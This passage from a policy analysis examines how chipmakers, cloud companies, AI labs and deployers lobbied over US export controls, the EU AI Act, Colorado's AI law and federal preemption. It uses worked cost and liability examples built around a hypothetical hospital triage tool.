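People who followed the market closely disagreed about whether American buyers were waiting for chips. Huang told investors in the summer of 2025 that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later said he meant cloud rentals, not its own chip sales. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia had had more willing customers than chips since 2022. Any chip sold to China would therefore have left one fewer for other customers.

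On the other side, CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Analyst Paul Triolo thought waits of several months might be normal for advanced chips.

Part of the disagreement was about whether selling weaker chips to China reduced the supply of better ones. Nvidia said its sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip than American clouds wanted, had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports AI safety legislation, replied that both kinds used the same components and came from the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory have made more of its best chips for Americans. If he was right, first refusal on finished H20s wouldn't have helped a cloud that wanted better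 chips much, but it might have persuaded Nvidia to make fewer H20s.

Nvidia's opposition is a little puzzling whether or not chips were in short supply. If they were, it could have sold them at home for a similar price. If they weren't, American buyers would have turned them down and Nvidia could have exported them. One explanation, from CSIS, is that the licensing paperwork would have delayed everyone's deliveries. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said such delays would be a gift to Huawei. Nvidia could also have lost Chinese customers for good if they stopped trusting it to deliver.

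Cloud companies might have supported the measure because they wanted the chips, wanted the exemption, or worried about China's military. Each motive would lead a somewhat different set of companies to support it.

| Company | Position on chips | Rents out computing power worldwide? | Position on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | buys many from Nvidia | yes | backed it publicly |
| Amazon | buys many; also designs its own | yes | reportedly backed it privately |
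| Google | buys many; relies heavily on its own | yes | silent |
| Meta | buys many from Nvidia | no | silent |
| Anthropic | rents many Amazon and Google chips | no | backed it |

Scarcity alone doesn't explain which companies supported the bill. Meta needed chips and had no customers in China to rent them to, so scarcity should have made it one of the keenest supporters. The exemption can explain why Meta differed from the two cloud companies that supported the bill. It was probably valuable to them, because American companies already needed licences to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East, where cloud companies wanted to build. The exemption doesn't explain Google's silence, since Google also has a worldwide cloud, but Google had less need of priority for Nvidia's chips.

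Meta's silence is weak evidence of its position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a company that spoke up risked Nvidia moving it "to the back of the line". Meta could have wanted the bill and been afraid to say so. The same fear would explain why Amazon kept its support private, but not why Microsoft supported the bill publicly.

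Security concerns explain Anthropic's support for the bill better than they explain the other companies' support. Anthropic had no large overseas cloud to exempt, and it had already asked for stricter export controls that spring. Some people suspect that it could risk annoying Nvidia because it relied less on Nvidia's chips. That would explain why it was willing to speak, but not why it wanted the bill. Amazon and Microsoft may have shared its worries about China, but the bill also offered them chips and easier building abroad, so we can't infer their motives from their support. A better test would be whether they still backed a version without the exemption.

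The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it on 9 October 2025. The House version had no equivalent, Sacks was urging lawmakers to drop the act, and congressional leaders left it out of the final bill that December. Nvidia and the White House had opposed the act, while two of the world's largest companies had supported it. The Trump administration's position probably mattered more than any company's. It wanted the world to build on American chips, and the act would have slowed exports.

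### Customer checks and caps

Cloud companies were less welcoming when Washington proposed rules for their own customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. The rules would have applied to American companies and their foreign resellers, so a customer who objected to the checks could have switched to a cloud company based elsewhere.

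The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a bigger threat to the clouds' growth. Oracle criticised it before publication, and Microsoft later asked the Trump administration to relax its caps on the middle group of countries. The rule did give large clouds a way around the national caps, because a company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the conditions, which included keeping at least 75 percent of the company's advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

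A percentage limit favours large companies. Under the 7 percent limit, a company would have needed about 714,000 chips in total to build a cluster of 50,000 in India. A hyperscaler might reach that number, but a small cloud company couldn't. A company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 in India.

Local companies were even worse off. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned that companies based in middle-group countries such as India or Poland faced "a significant disadvantage" unless they won a separate authorisation. Without one, they would have had to race each other for their country's quota.

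So Microsoft could have gained market share in India from a rule it disliked. It is less clear whether it would have gained in absolute terms, because it too would have had to limit its building, and a country that disliked depending on an American quota could have turned to Chinese suppliers. Oracle had fewer chips than its bigger rivals, which left it less room under the percentage limits and is consistent with its stronger opposition. The rule never took full effect, so there are no sales figures to check this.

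### Renting what you can't buy

The original chip controls covered shipments but not rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas data centres would provide about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that capacity was in South-East Asia.

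Some of the cloud companies renting chips to Chinese firms were American. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in early 2025 that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. If Patel was right, Oracle had much more to lose from limits on renting out chips than from limits on selling them, though the companies' own figures could be different now.

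The Commerce Department had long told cloud companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export. But in May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for military uses. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear power to regulate such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected significant disruption for cloud companies, which had built their compliance systems on the old interpretation for nearly 20 years.

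On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. The rule also covers indirect use, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

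The duty continues after the sale. If a foreign data centre later begins renting that much power to a Chinese company, its owner needs a licence, even if the chips have been running for years. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. If a customer refuses to explain who rents the machines, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, or the government will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

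One exception could matter to the companies that rent computing power to ByteDance. Computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses which video to show next, doesn't count towards the limit. Katten advises companies to check before relying on this exception, because another passage of the rule suggests that such services need a licence after 90 days. Systems that generate text or video don't qualify for the exception.

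The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. A cloud company challenging the rule could cite that support as evidence that the department lacks the authority. It would lose this argument if Congress passed the act, so it has a reason to oppose the act even though the rule already imposes most of the burden.

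Nvidia lobbied against the rule and warned its customers about the act. It also said it would stop selling to companies that rented more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Under that policy, a cloud with 100,000 processors could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, while the new rule requires a licence at about 750 H100s. Nvidia's threshold matches an older control, which the department has now confirmed applies when a Chinese company uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's capacity. Nvidia seems to have been asking its customers to do roughly what the law already required.

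### Are large clouds better placed?

Some costs of checking customers are fixed, such as software that traces who owns each one, and these are a heavier burden for a small cloud, as they are for a small lab. But a small cloud often has far fewer customers to check. A company that rents its whole data centre to ten tenants can ask each tenant who its owners are. A hyperscaler has a huge number of accounts and sells through resellers. Its data centres are also more likely to be linked, so several small rentals at different sites could together exceed the limit. The smallest operators have little to worry about, because a single site with 500 H100s can't exceed a limit of 750, even if all its customers are Chinese.

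Losing customers will probably cost a mid-sized cloud more than the paperwork will. If Chinese tenants provide 40 percent of its revenue, it has to replace them quickly or miss payments on its chips. A hyperscaler might have only 1 percent of its revenue at stake. Katten also advises lenders to examine export-control risks before they finance data centres, and these checks would make borrowing harder for a small cloud that buys chips on credit. Hyperscalers can pay for more of their chips out of profits.

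A company's nationality matters at least as much as its size. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but it exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports. A small American company can therefore get chips for a Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a large Malaysian company has to apply for one. If the licence takes four months, and the Malaysian company would have earned $1,000 a month on each of 10,000 chips, the wait costs it $40 million.

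The exclusion is a real but narrow advantage for American clouds. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites an earlier report that the rule would exempt American-operated data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries. In Katten's account of the final rule, the exclusion covers only the new licences for those five countries. It doesn't let Oracle or Google rent a large cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance.

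An American cloud company with no Chinese tenants should gain most from the rule, because it can keep building while local competitors wait for chips. One that depends on ByteDance could lose more in rent than it gains from weaker competition, though in a shortage it could find another tenant within weeks.

The rule is bad for Nvidia partly because it hurts local and specialist clouds, which mostly buy Nvidia's chips. The hyperscalers also have their own designs. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with the leading AI developers had fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Anything that moves customers from a small cloud to a hyperscaler could reduce that share further.

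### Shares in the labs

Nvidia and the three largest clouds have all bought into the companies that use their products.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converts all its notes | roughly 5%, for $50bn |
| Google | 13.4% | none disclosed |
| Microsoft | part of a $26bn private share sale | about 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds |
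| Nvidia | $10bn in the same share sale | $30bn investment announced in February 2026 |

The Amazon and Google percentages come from Anthropic's prospectus, and Nvidia's share of the private sale comes from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the investments by Amazon and Nvidia, and Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports the *Financial Times*' estimate of Amazon's stake. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its funding round in March, so Nvidia's $30 billion would have bought about 3.5 percent of the company.

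These stakes are large even for the investors. At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November. At that valuation, Amazon's 5 percent stake would be worth roughly $60 billion.

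The commentator M. G. Siegler argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that such investments are hedges on the big companies' own AI work. If Gemini loses customers to Claude, Google recovers some of the loss through its Anthropic shares. The hedge also makes Google's interests as a lobbyist harder to judge. A rule that burdened Anthropic and spared Google would help Gemini, but every $10 billion it took off Anthropic's value would cost Google $1.34 billion.

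Owning a stake in a lab can change whether a company gains or loses from a regulation. Suppose a limit on open-weight models would cost Amazon $2 billion in profit from customers who run open models on its machines, but would make Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a stake, worth $10 billion more.

| Share of Anthropic counted | Gain on the shares | Lost hosting profit | Amazon's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
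| 14.6% | $1.46bn | $2bn | −$0.54bn |
| 23.6% | $2.36bn | $2bn | +$0.36bn |

The higher figure is probably the better guide to Amazon's interest. Amazon's remaining notes convert into shares at about $2 or $5 each, depending on the year it bought them, so at a price of $83 they are worth nearly as much as the shares they convert into, and their value already rises and falls with Anthropic's. Yet Amazon signed the open-weights letter in July, while Anthropic refused to. Amazon may have expected to lose more hosting business than in this example, or thought that its signature would change nothing.

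Nvidia's stakes in AI labs are too small to outweigh its main business. If a ban on sales to China cost Nvidia $5 billion, a 3.5 percent stake in OpenAI would offset the loss only if the ban raised OpenAI's value by $143 billion. So it's not surprising that Nvidia fought export controls while it owned part of a lab that could benefit from them. It also bought shares in Anthropic, which had been lobbying for tighter limits on Nvidia's exports since 2025. The investments make more sense as a way to keep customers, because a lab with more money can buy more chips.

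It's harder to tell whether the investors influence what the labs ask for. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and the lab's founders keep control through a special class of stock. But the two companies could still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the clouds might put their own computing needs first, or those of competing labs they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

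Amazon and Google may have influenced Anthropic's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047. Both were already investors in Anthropic when it asked legislators to remove the bill's requirement that cloud companies check their customers. Removing the checks would have saved money for the two companies, which were also Anthropic's main suppliers. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements. That may have been its real reason, although the federal requirements had been proposed that January and were still only a proposal while the bill was under consideration.

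Amazon has also acted against the value of its stake in Anthropic. A report by its researchers led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model on which Amazon earned fees. Its investments alone would have suggested that it would report the findings only to Anthropic. But Amazon also had cloud customers to protect from hackers and its own models to sell, and either could have mattered more to it than a few weeks of lost fees.

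## Model providers and deployers: who carries the duties

Many of the clouds' customers are deployers. The law has to place the duty to prevent harm from a model on the company that built it, the deployer that uses it, or both. Each has a reason to lobby for the other to carry that duty.

### A hospital buys triage software

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads nurses' notes in the emergency department and ranks patients by urgency. A small company makes it, using a lab's general-purpose model through an API. The software ranks a man with an unusual kind of heart attack near the bottom, and he dies in the waiting room.

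Any of the three organisations could be at fault. The lab may have updated its model and made it worse at reading medical shorthand. The software company may have tested only textbook cases. Or the hospital may have told its nurses to stop double-checking the rankings.

| | Lab | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the model learned from | yes | no | no |
| Can test the model | fully | from the outside | on its own patients |
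| Knows the model will rank patients | only if somebody tells it | yes | yes |
| Sees what happens to those patients | no | only if the hospital shares records | yes |

Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should go to whoever controls a risk and can foresee it. Teichmann also considers who benefits and who is able to act. In the hospital case, these principles divide the duty between the lab and the hospital. The lab can foresee that its model will sometimes misread a text and is the only party that can retrain it, while only the hospital can make sure that a nurse is watching.

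Cost matters as well, because a lab can do some checks once for all its customers. If a check costs the lab U, and would cost each of n software companies D, it is cheaper upstream when

U < n × D

Suppose a thorough test of the model costs the lab $2 million, while 300 software companies would each have to spend $100,000 to learn the same thing from the outside. Together, the companies would spend $30 million. Even if the lab ran the test and recovered its whole cost through higher prices, each company would pay only about $6,700.

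A lab might still object, because it may not be able to raise its price if customers can switch to an open-weight model, and because it may fear claims over uses it never knew about. But passing the duty to its customers can lose the lab more money than it saves. If the cost of testing drove away 100 of the 300 companies, and the lab had been earning $50,000 a year from each, it would lose $5 million a year to avoid a $2 million test.

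**Contracts can move the cost again.** Suppose a court awards the man's family $3 million and orders the three organisations to pay equal shares. The software company had accepted the lab's standard terms, which required it to reimburse the lab for any claim arising from the product (an indemnity).

| | Court's division | After the indemnity | If the software company has only $1.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
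| Lab pays | $1m | nothing | $0.8m |
| Software company pays | $1m | $2m | $1.2m |
| Hospital pays | $1m | $1m | $1m |

In the last column, the software company pays the family its $1 million and has $200,000 left for the lab. An indemnity from a small company may therefore not cover the lab's full loss, which gives the lab some reason to care about its customers' safety even when the contract favors it. A large hospital chain might have enough bargaining power to get an indemnity of its own, but a small software company dealing with a leading lab probably wouldn't.

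It is easier to transfer money by contract than to transfer a legal duty. If the law requires a hospital to keep records, the hospital can pay someone else to keep them, but the regulator will still hold the hospital responsible if they are missing.

### The fight over Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and attached strict duties to "high-risk" ones in areas including employment, education and law enforcement. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so in the hospital case the software company would have had most of the compliance work and the lab almost none.

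In 2022 France, which then chaired the council of member governments, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems too. Google told the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of those systems. It wanted whoever adapted a model for a high-risk task to be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the council next, that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements for a general-purpose tool without knowing its purpose.

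OpenAI made a similar case in a seven-page paper that it sent to European officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company argued GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI worried that the proposed wording would make all its general-purpose systems high-risk by default.

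The companies were partly right about purpose. A lab can't measure how well its model ranks patients if it doesn't know about the triage software. But it can record what data it used, test the model for common errors and describe its weaknesses without knowing about the hospital.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small technology companies, wanted those duties to fall on the model providers. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it went through the draft's requirements one by one. A small company that rents a model through an API can't check the quality of training data it doesn't have. It can't write full technical documentation for somebody else's model or build accuracy into it afterwards. It also can't guarantee that the lab managed risks and quality properly during development, so it would depend on the lab's good faith.

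Other groups representing small companies took the opposite side. In September 2022 BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging EU institutions to reject the rules for general-purpose AI. The alliance's secretary general told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some companies in the alliance's network to sign, and that the alliance had advised them not to. Another network, Allied for Startups, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it said it forms its positions with its start-up members and that many European start-ups would fall under the rules too.

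That defence is plausible, because "start-up" covers companies with different interests. A start-up that builds triage software on a lab's model gains when the lab does more of the compliance work, while one that trains its own general-purpose model has to do that work itself.

Member governments put off the decision in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, by asking the Commission to work out the rules later. The European Parliament's version, in June 2023, went further. It required providers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build, to assess risks and disclose information, but it did not treat all such models as high-risk. It also left out an amendment, opposed by OpenAI, that would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for a person's. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they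 asked for".

OpenAI did better than it would have under the toughest amendments, but worse than under the Commission's first draft, which would have placed no duties on its models. The documents show what the company asked for, but they can't show how much its paper changed lawmakers' minds, since others were asking for the same thing.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

In autumn 2023, the strongest resistance came from Europe's own labs and the governments that wanted them to succeed. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding that year, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), cites his move from government to Mistral, where he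 also became a shareholder, as an example of the revolving door.

France, Germany and Italy then proposed that providers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because the three governments resisted any rules for these models.

This was the familiar complaint that rules protect the leaders from newcomers, and it is more convincing for Mistral, which then had eighteen people, than for Google. But self-regulation would have freed Google and OpenAI from the rules too. Google had asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models, while Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only the most capable ones. On this point, Mistral and its biggest rivals could gain from the same lobbying, even if Mistral gained more relative to its size.

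The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed outside assessments of dominant providers and lighter treatment for start-ups and medium-sized companies. Regulators would identify the dominant providers by computing power, number of end users and number of business customers. The proposal suited the alliance's small-business members well because it would make the American labs' models safer without discouraging a European competitor that might bring prices down.

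Large European deployers didn't necessarily want the duties to fall on model providers either. Cédric O and the chairman of Airbus helped to organise an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs for companies that develop or implement foundation models. A large manufacturer may have expected to fine-tune models itself, or feared that labs would keep their best products out of Europe.

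The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) cited Commission data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. It used the figure to argue for lighter rules. But part of that money would go toward learning about the underlying model, so the figure also supports requiring the lab to do that work once.

### What each company has to do

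The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts duties on all three organisations in the hospital case. It lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the software company is a provider because it supplies a finished AI system, even though it is a customer of the lab.

| Organisation | Role in the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | provider of a general-purpose model | document the model and its tests; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
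| Software company | provider of a high-risk system | manage risks; test accuracy; write instructions; complete a conformity assessment before sale |
| Hospital | deployer | follow the instructions; train staff and have people oversee the system; keep its automatic logs for at least six months |

The hospital must also stop using the software if it turns out to be dangerous. If a lab's model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the lab must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act gives open-source developers some relief, partly because they can't control what happens to their models after release.

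A company can become a provider without intending to. If the hospital skipped the software company and used an ordinary chatbot for triage, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the conformity assessment itself. Teichmann describes uncertainty about when a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a model provider's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a small software company would rarely approach.

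The software company has the most work to do in this case, much as Google and Microsoft had wanted in 2022. The small-business alliance mostly won information. The lab has to tell the software company enough about the model's abilities and limits for the company to comply with its own duties. How useful this is depends on the quality of the lab's documents. If they leave out how the model handles medical shorthand, the software company has to ask the lab or test the model itself.

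None of this determines who compensates the patient's family. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but dropped it in 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software sold from 9 December 2026 and could make the lab liable as the maker of a component. The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but they can't remove the patient's claim that way.

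### The Code of Practice and the delay

The Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that gives labs a more detailed way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way.

Labs lobbied over the code, as they had over the Act. Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Birhane and colleagues say successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional.

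Google signed in the end, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

The transparency chapter is probably the most useful one for the software company, because it includes a standard form on which a lab describes its model. A lab that did not sign up still has to give its customers the information, but they may find it harder to compare with a competitor's.

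A lab's signature on the code is weak evidence of whether it wanted the duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had argued against binding rules in 2023, but by 2025 those rules were law. Labs then had to either follow the code or convince regulators some other way that they complied.

A year later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The triage software could fall under either date, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

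The delay didn't suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, by at least 16 months. During that time the lab has to document its model, while the software company and the hospital don't yet have to meet most of their own duties. Small software companies temporarily got something close to the division of labour they had wanted.

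Small companies had also asked for more time. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out that only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that would supervise companies. It argued that large model providers with compliance teams could absorb the cost of guessing what the rules meant, but small companies couldn't.

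In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that the wider package of changes to EU digital law was largely the result of Big Tech lobbying (Business and Human Rights Centre, *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*). This is compatible with the small companies' request, since a delay for high-risk systems can also help Google and Microsoft, which sell finished AI products as well as models.

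### What 505 organisations told the Commission

Lobbying papers come disproportionately from companies with offices in Brussels. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used a broader sample in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, drawn from responses to a public consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020, before it drafted the Act. They removed private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity, which reduced the sample from 1,216 responses to 505. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of those.

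The researchers averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about its concerns over AI, such as discrimination or danger to safety. They also averaged its answers to six questions about the importance of mandatory requirements, including human oversight and clear liability rules. Each answer ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
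|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. This gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology companies rated mandatory requirements 4.06 and other businesses rated them 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

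This is weak evidence that providers and deployers agreed. Many of the 52 technology respondents may themselves have been deployers, building products on other companies' AI. Respondents rated the importance of each requirement but weren't asked who should carry it out, so a lab and a hospital could both give human oversight a 5 while each expected the other to pay for it. The consultation also closed more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when few companies had any reason to think about general-purpose models.

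Tallberg and colleagues were cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that took part. Their figures are good evidence against the idea that European business opposed regulation in general, but they don't show how businesses wanted to divide the duties between model providers and deployers.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to divide the duties between developers and deployers. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans and health care. The Act required both groups to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their systems every year.

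Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that regretted the later changes. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that summer, where they again failed to rewrite the act but moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to ComplianceHub's *Colorado SB189 Passed* (2026).

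On 14 May, weeks before the act was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | duty of care against discrimination | transparency and record-keeping |
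| Deployers | duty of care; risk programmes; yearly impact assessments | transparency and record-keeping; explanations to people affected |
| Discrimination claims | existing law, plus the new duty of care | existing law, with liability divided by fault |

Developers and deployers both gained from the change, and deployers were relieved of the longer list of duties. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs, and mentions warnings from technology companies that the old act would drive business out of the state. The dispute was mainly over how heavy the duties should be, and developers and deployers shared an interest in lowering their costs under this law.

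The hospital may be an exception. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new act extends to health-care and financial organisations. A hospital that had expected the old act not to cover it could therefore have more to do under the new, lighter one.

Under the new act, courts can hold developers and deployers liable for discrimination in proportion to their fault. The act also voids contractual indemnities that would shield a party from liability for its own discrimination, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

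Suppose the triage software regularly ranks deaf patients too low, and a court awards them $1 million. The court finds the lab 20 percent at fault, the software company 50 percent and the hospital 30 percent. If the lab counts as a developer under the act, it pays $200,000 and can't use its standard terms to collect that from the software company. This limit protects small companies that have no power to negotiate.

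But the protection covers only discrimination. If the software misses a heart attack for reasons unrelated to the patient's disability, race or sex, the indemnity could still require the software company to pay the lab's share. The lab can also charge more to cover the risk, or refuse to sell for medical uses in Colorado.

### The line between building and using

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating how developers build AI, which is half of what Colorado regulated. States could still regulate the use of AI within their borders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This preemption of state law by federal law would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The year before, the Senate had voted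 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the clause would cover what a developer does before deployment. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would stay in force. Trahan's office said the clause would cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content.

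A state that was worried about triage software would have fewer companies to turn to.

| Possible state rule | Could the state still pass it? | Who would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Labs must publish a summary of their training data | no | lab |
| Labs must test models for medical errors before release | no | lab |
| Software companies must document their products for hospitals | unclear | software company |
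| A nurse must check every ranking | yes | hospital |
| Hospitals must tell patients that software ranked them | yes | hospital |

After a death like the one in the example, legislators would still want to act, and the rules they could still pass would mostly apply to the hospital. Requiring hospitals to check the model's rankings is useful, but a check by a tired nurse who sees 60 patients a night is a poor substitute for a better model. State rules would also make every hospital repeat the same work, even where the lab could fix the problem once.

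Supporters of letting states regulate how models are used, but not how they are built, argue that hospitals are local and already licensed by states, while a lab sells the same model in all fifty. State rules for training that model could conflict, and one state's rule could determine what every other state gets. Critics answer that the way developers build a model matters most for safety, so the merit of a ban on state rules depends on the federal rules that replace them. The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules for catastrophic risks at the largest labs, but a model that misreads medical notes probably wouldn't meet its definition of a catastrophe.

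A lab could gain from the clause because it would face one set of rules for building models instead of several, and because duties covering many ordinary harms would move to its customers. The gain would be limited, since general consumer law would still apply and state rules on using chatbots would still bind OpenAI as the deployer of ChatGPT.

States could also try to reach labs through their customers. A law might forbid hospitals to use a triage tool unless the lab behind it had published its test results. The law would formally regulate use, but the labs would probably argue in court that it actually regulated development. A state that runs public hospitals could put the same condition in its purchasing contracts, which may be harder to challenge.

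By mid-September 2026 the draft had been split into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Obernolte's federal safety bill would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other companies' AI. If Congress passed both parts, a hospital would have little to worry about from federal law and would need to watch state legislation instead.

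## Auditors, evaluators and compliance vendors

Auditors, testers, lawyers and software vendors gain most directly from regulation. Each new duty creates business for them, because labs, software companies and hospitals can all pay outsiders to help them comply. A lab profits from a rule only if the rule weakens its rivals enough to raise prices, while an auditor can profit as soon as the law requires someone to hire one.

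### Who pays the checkers

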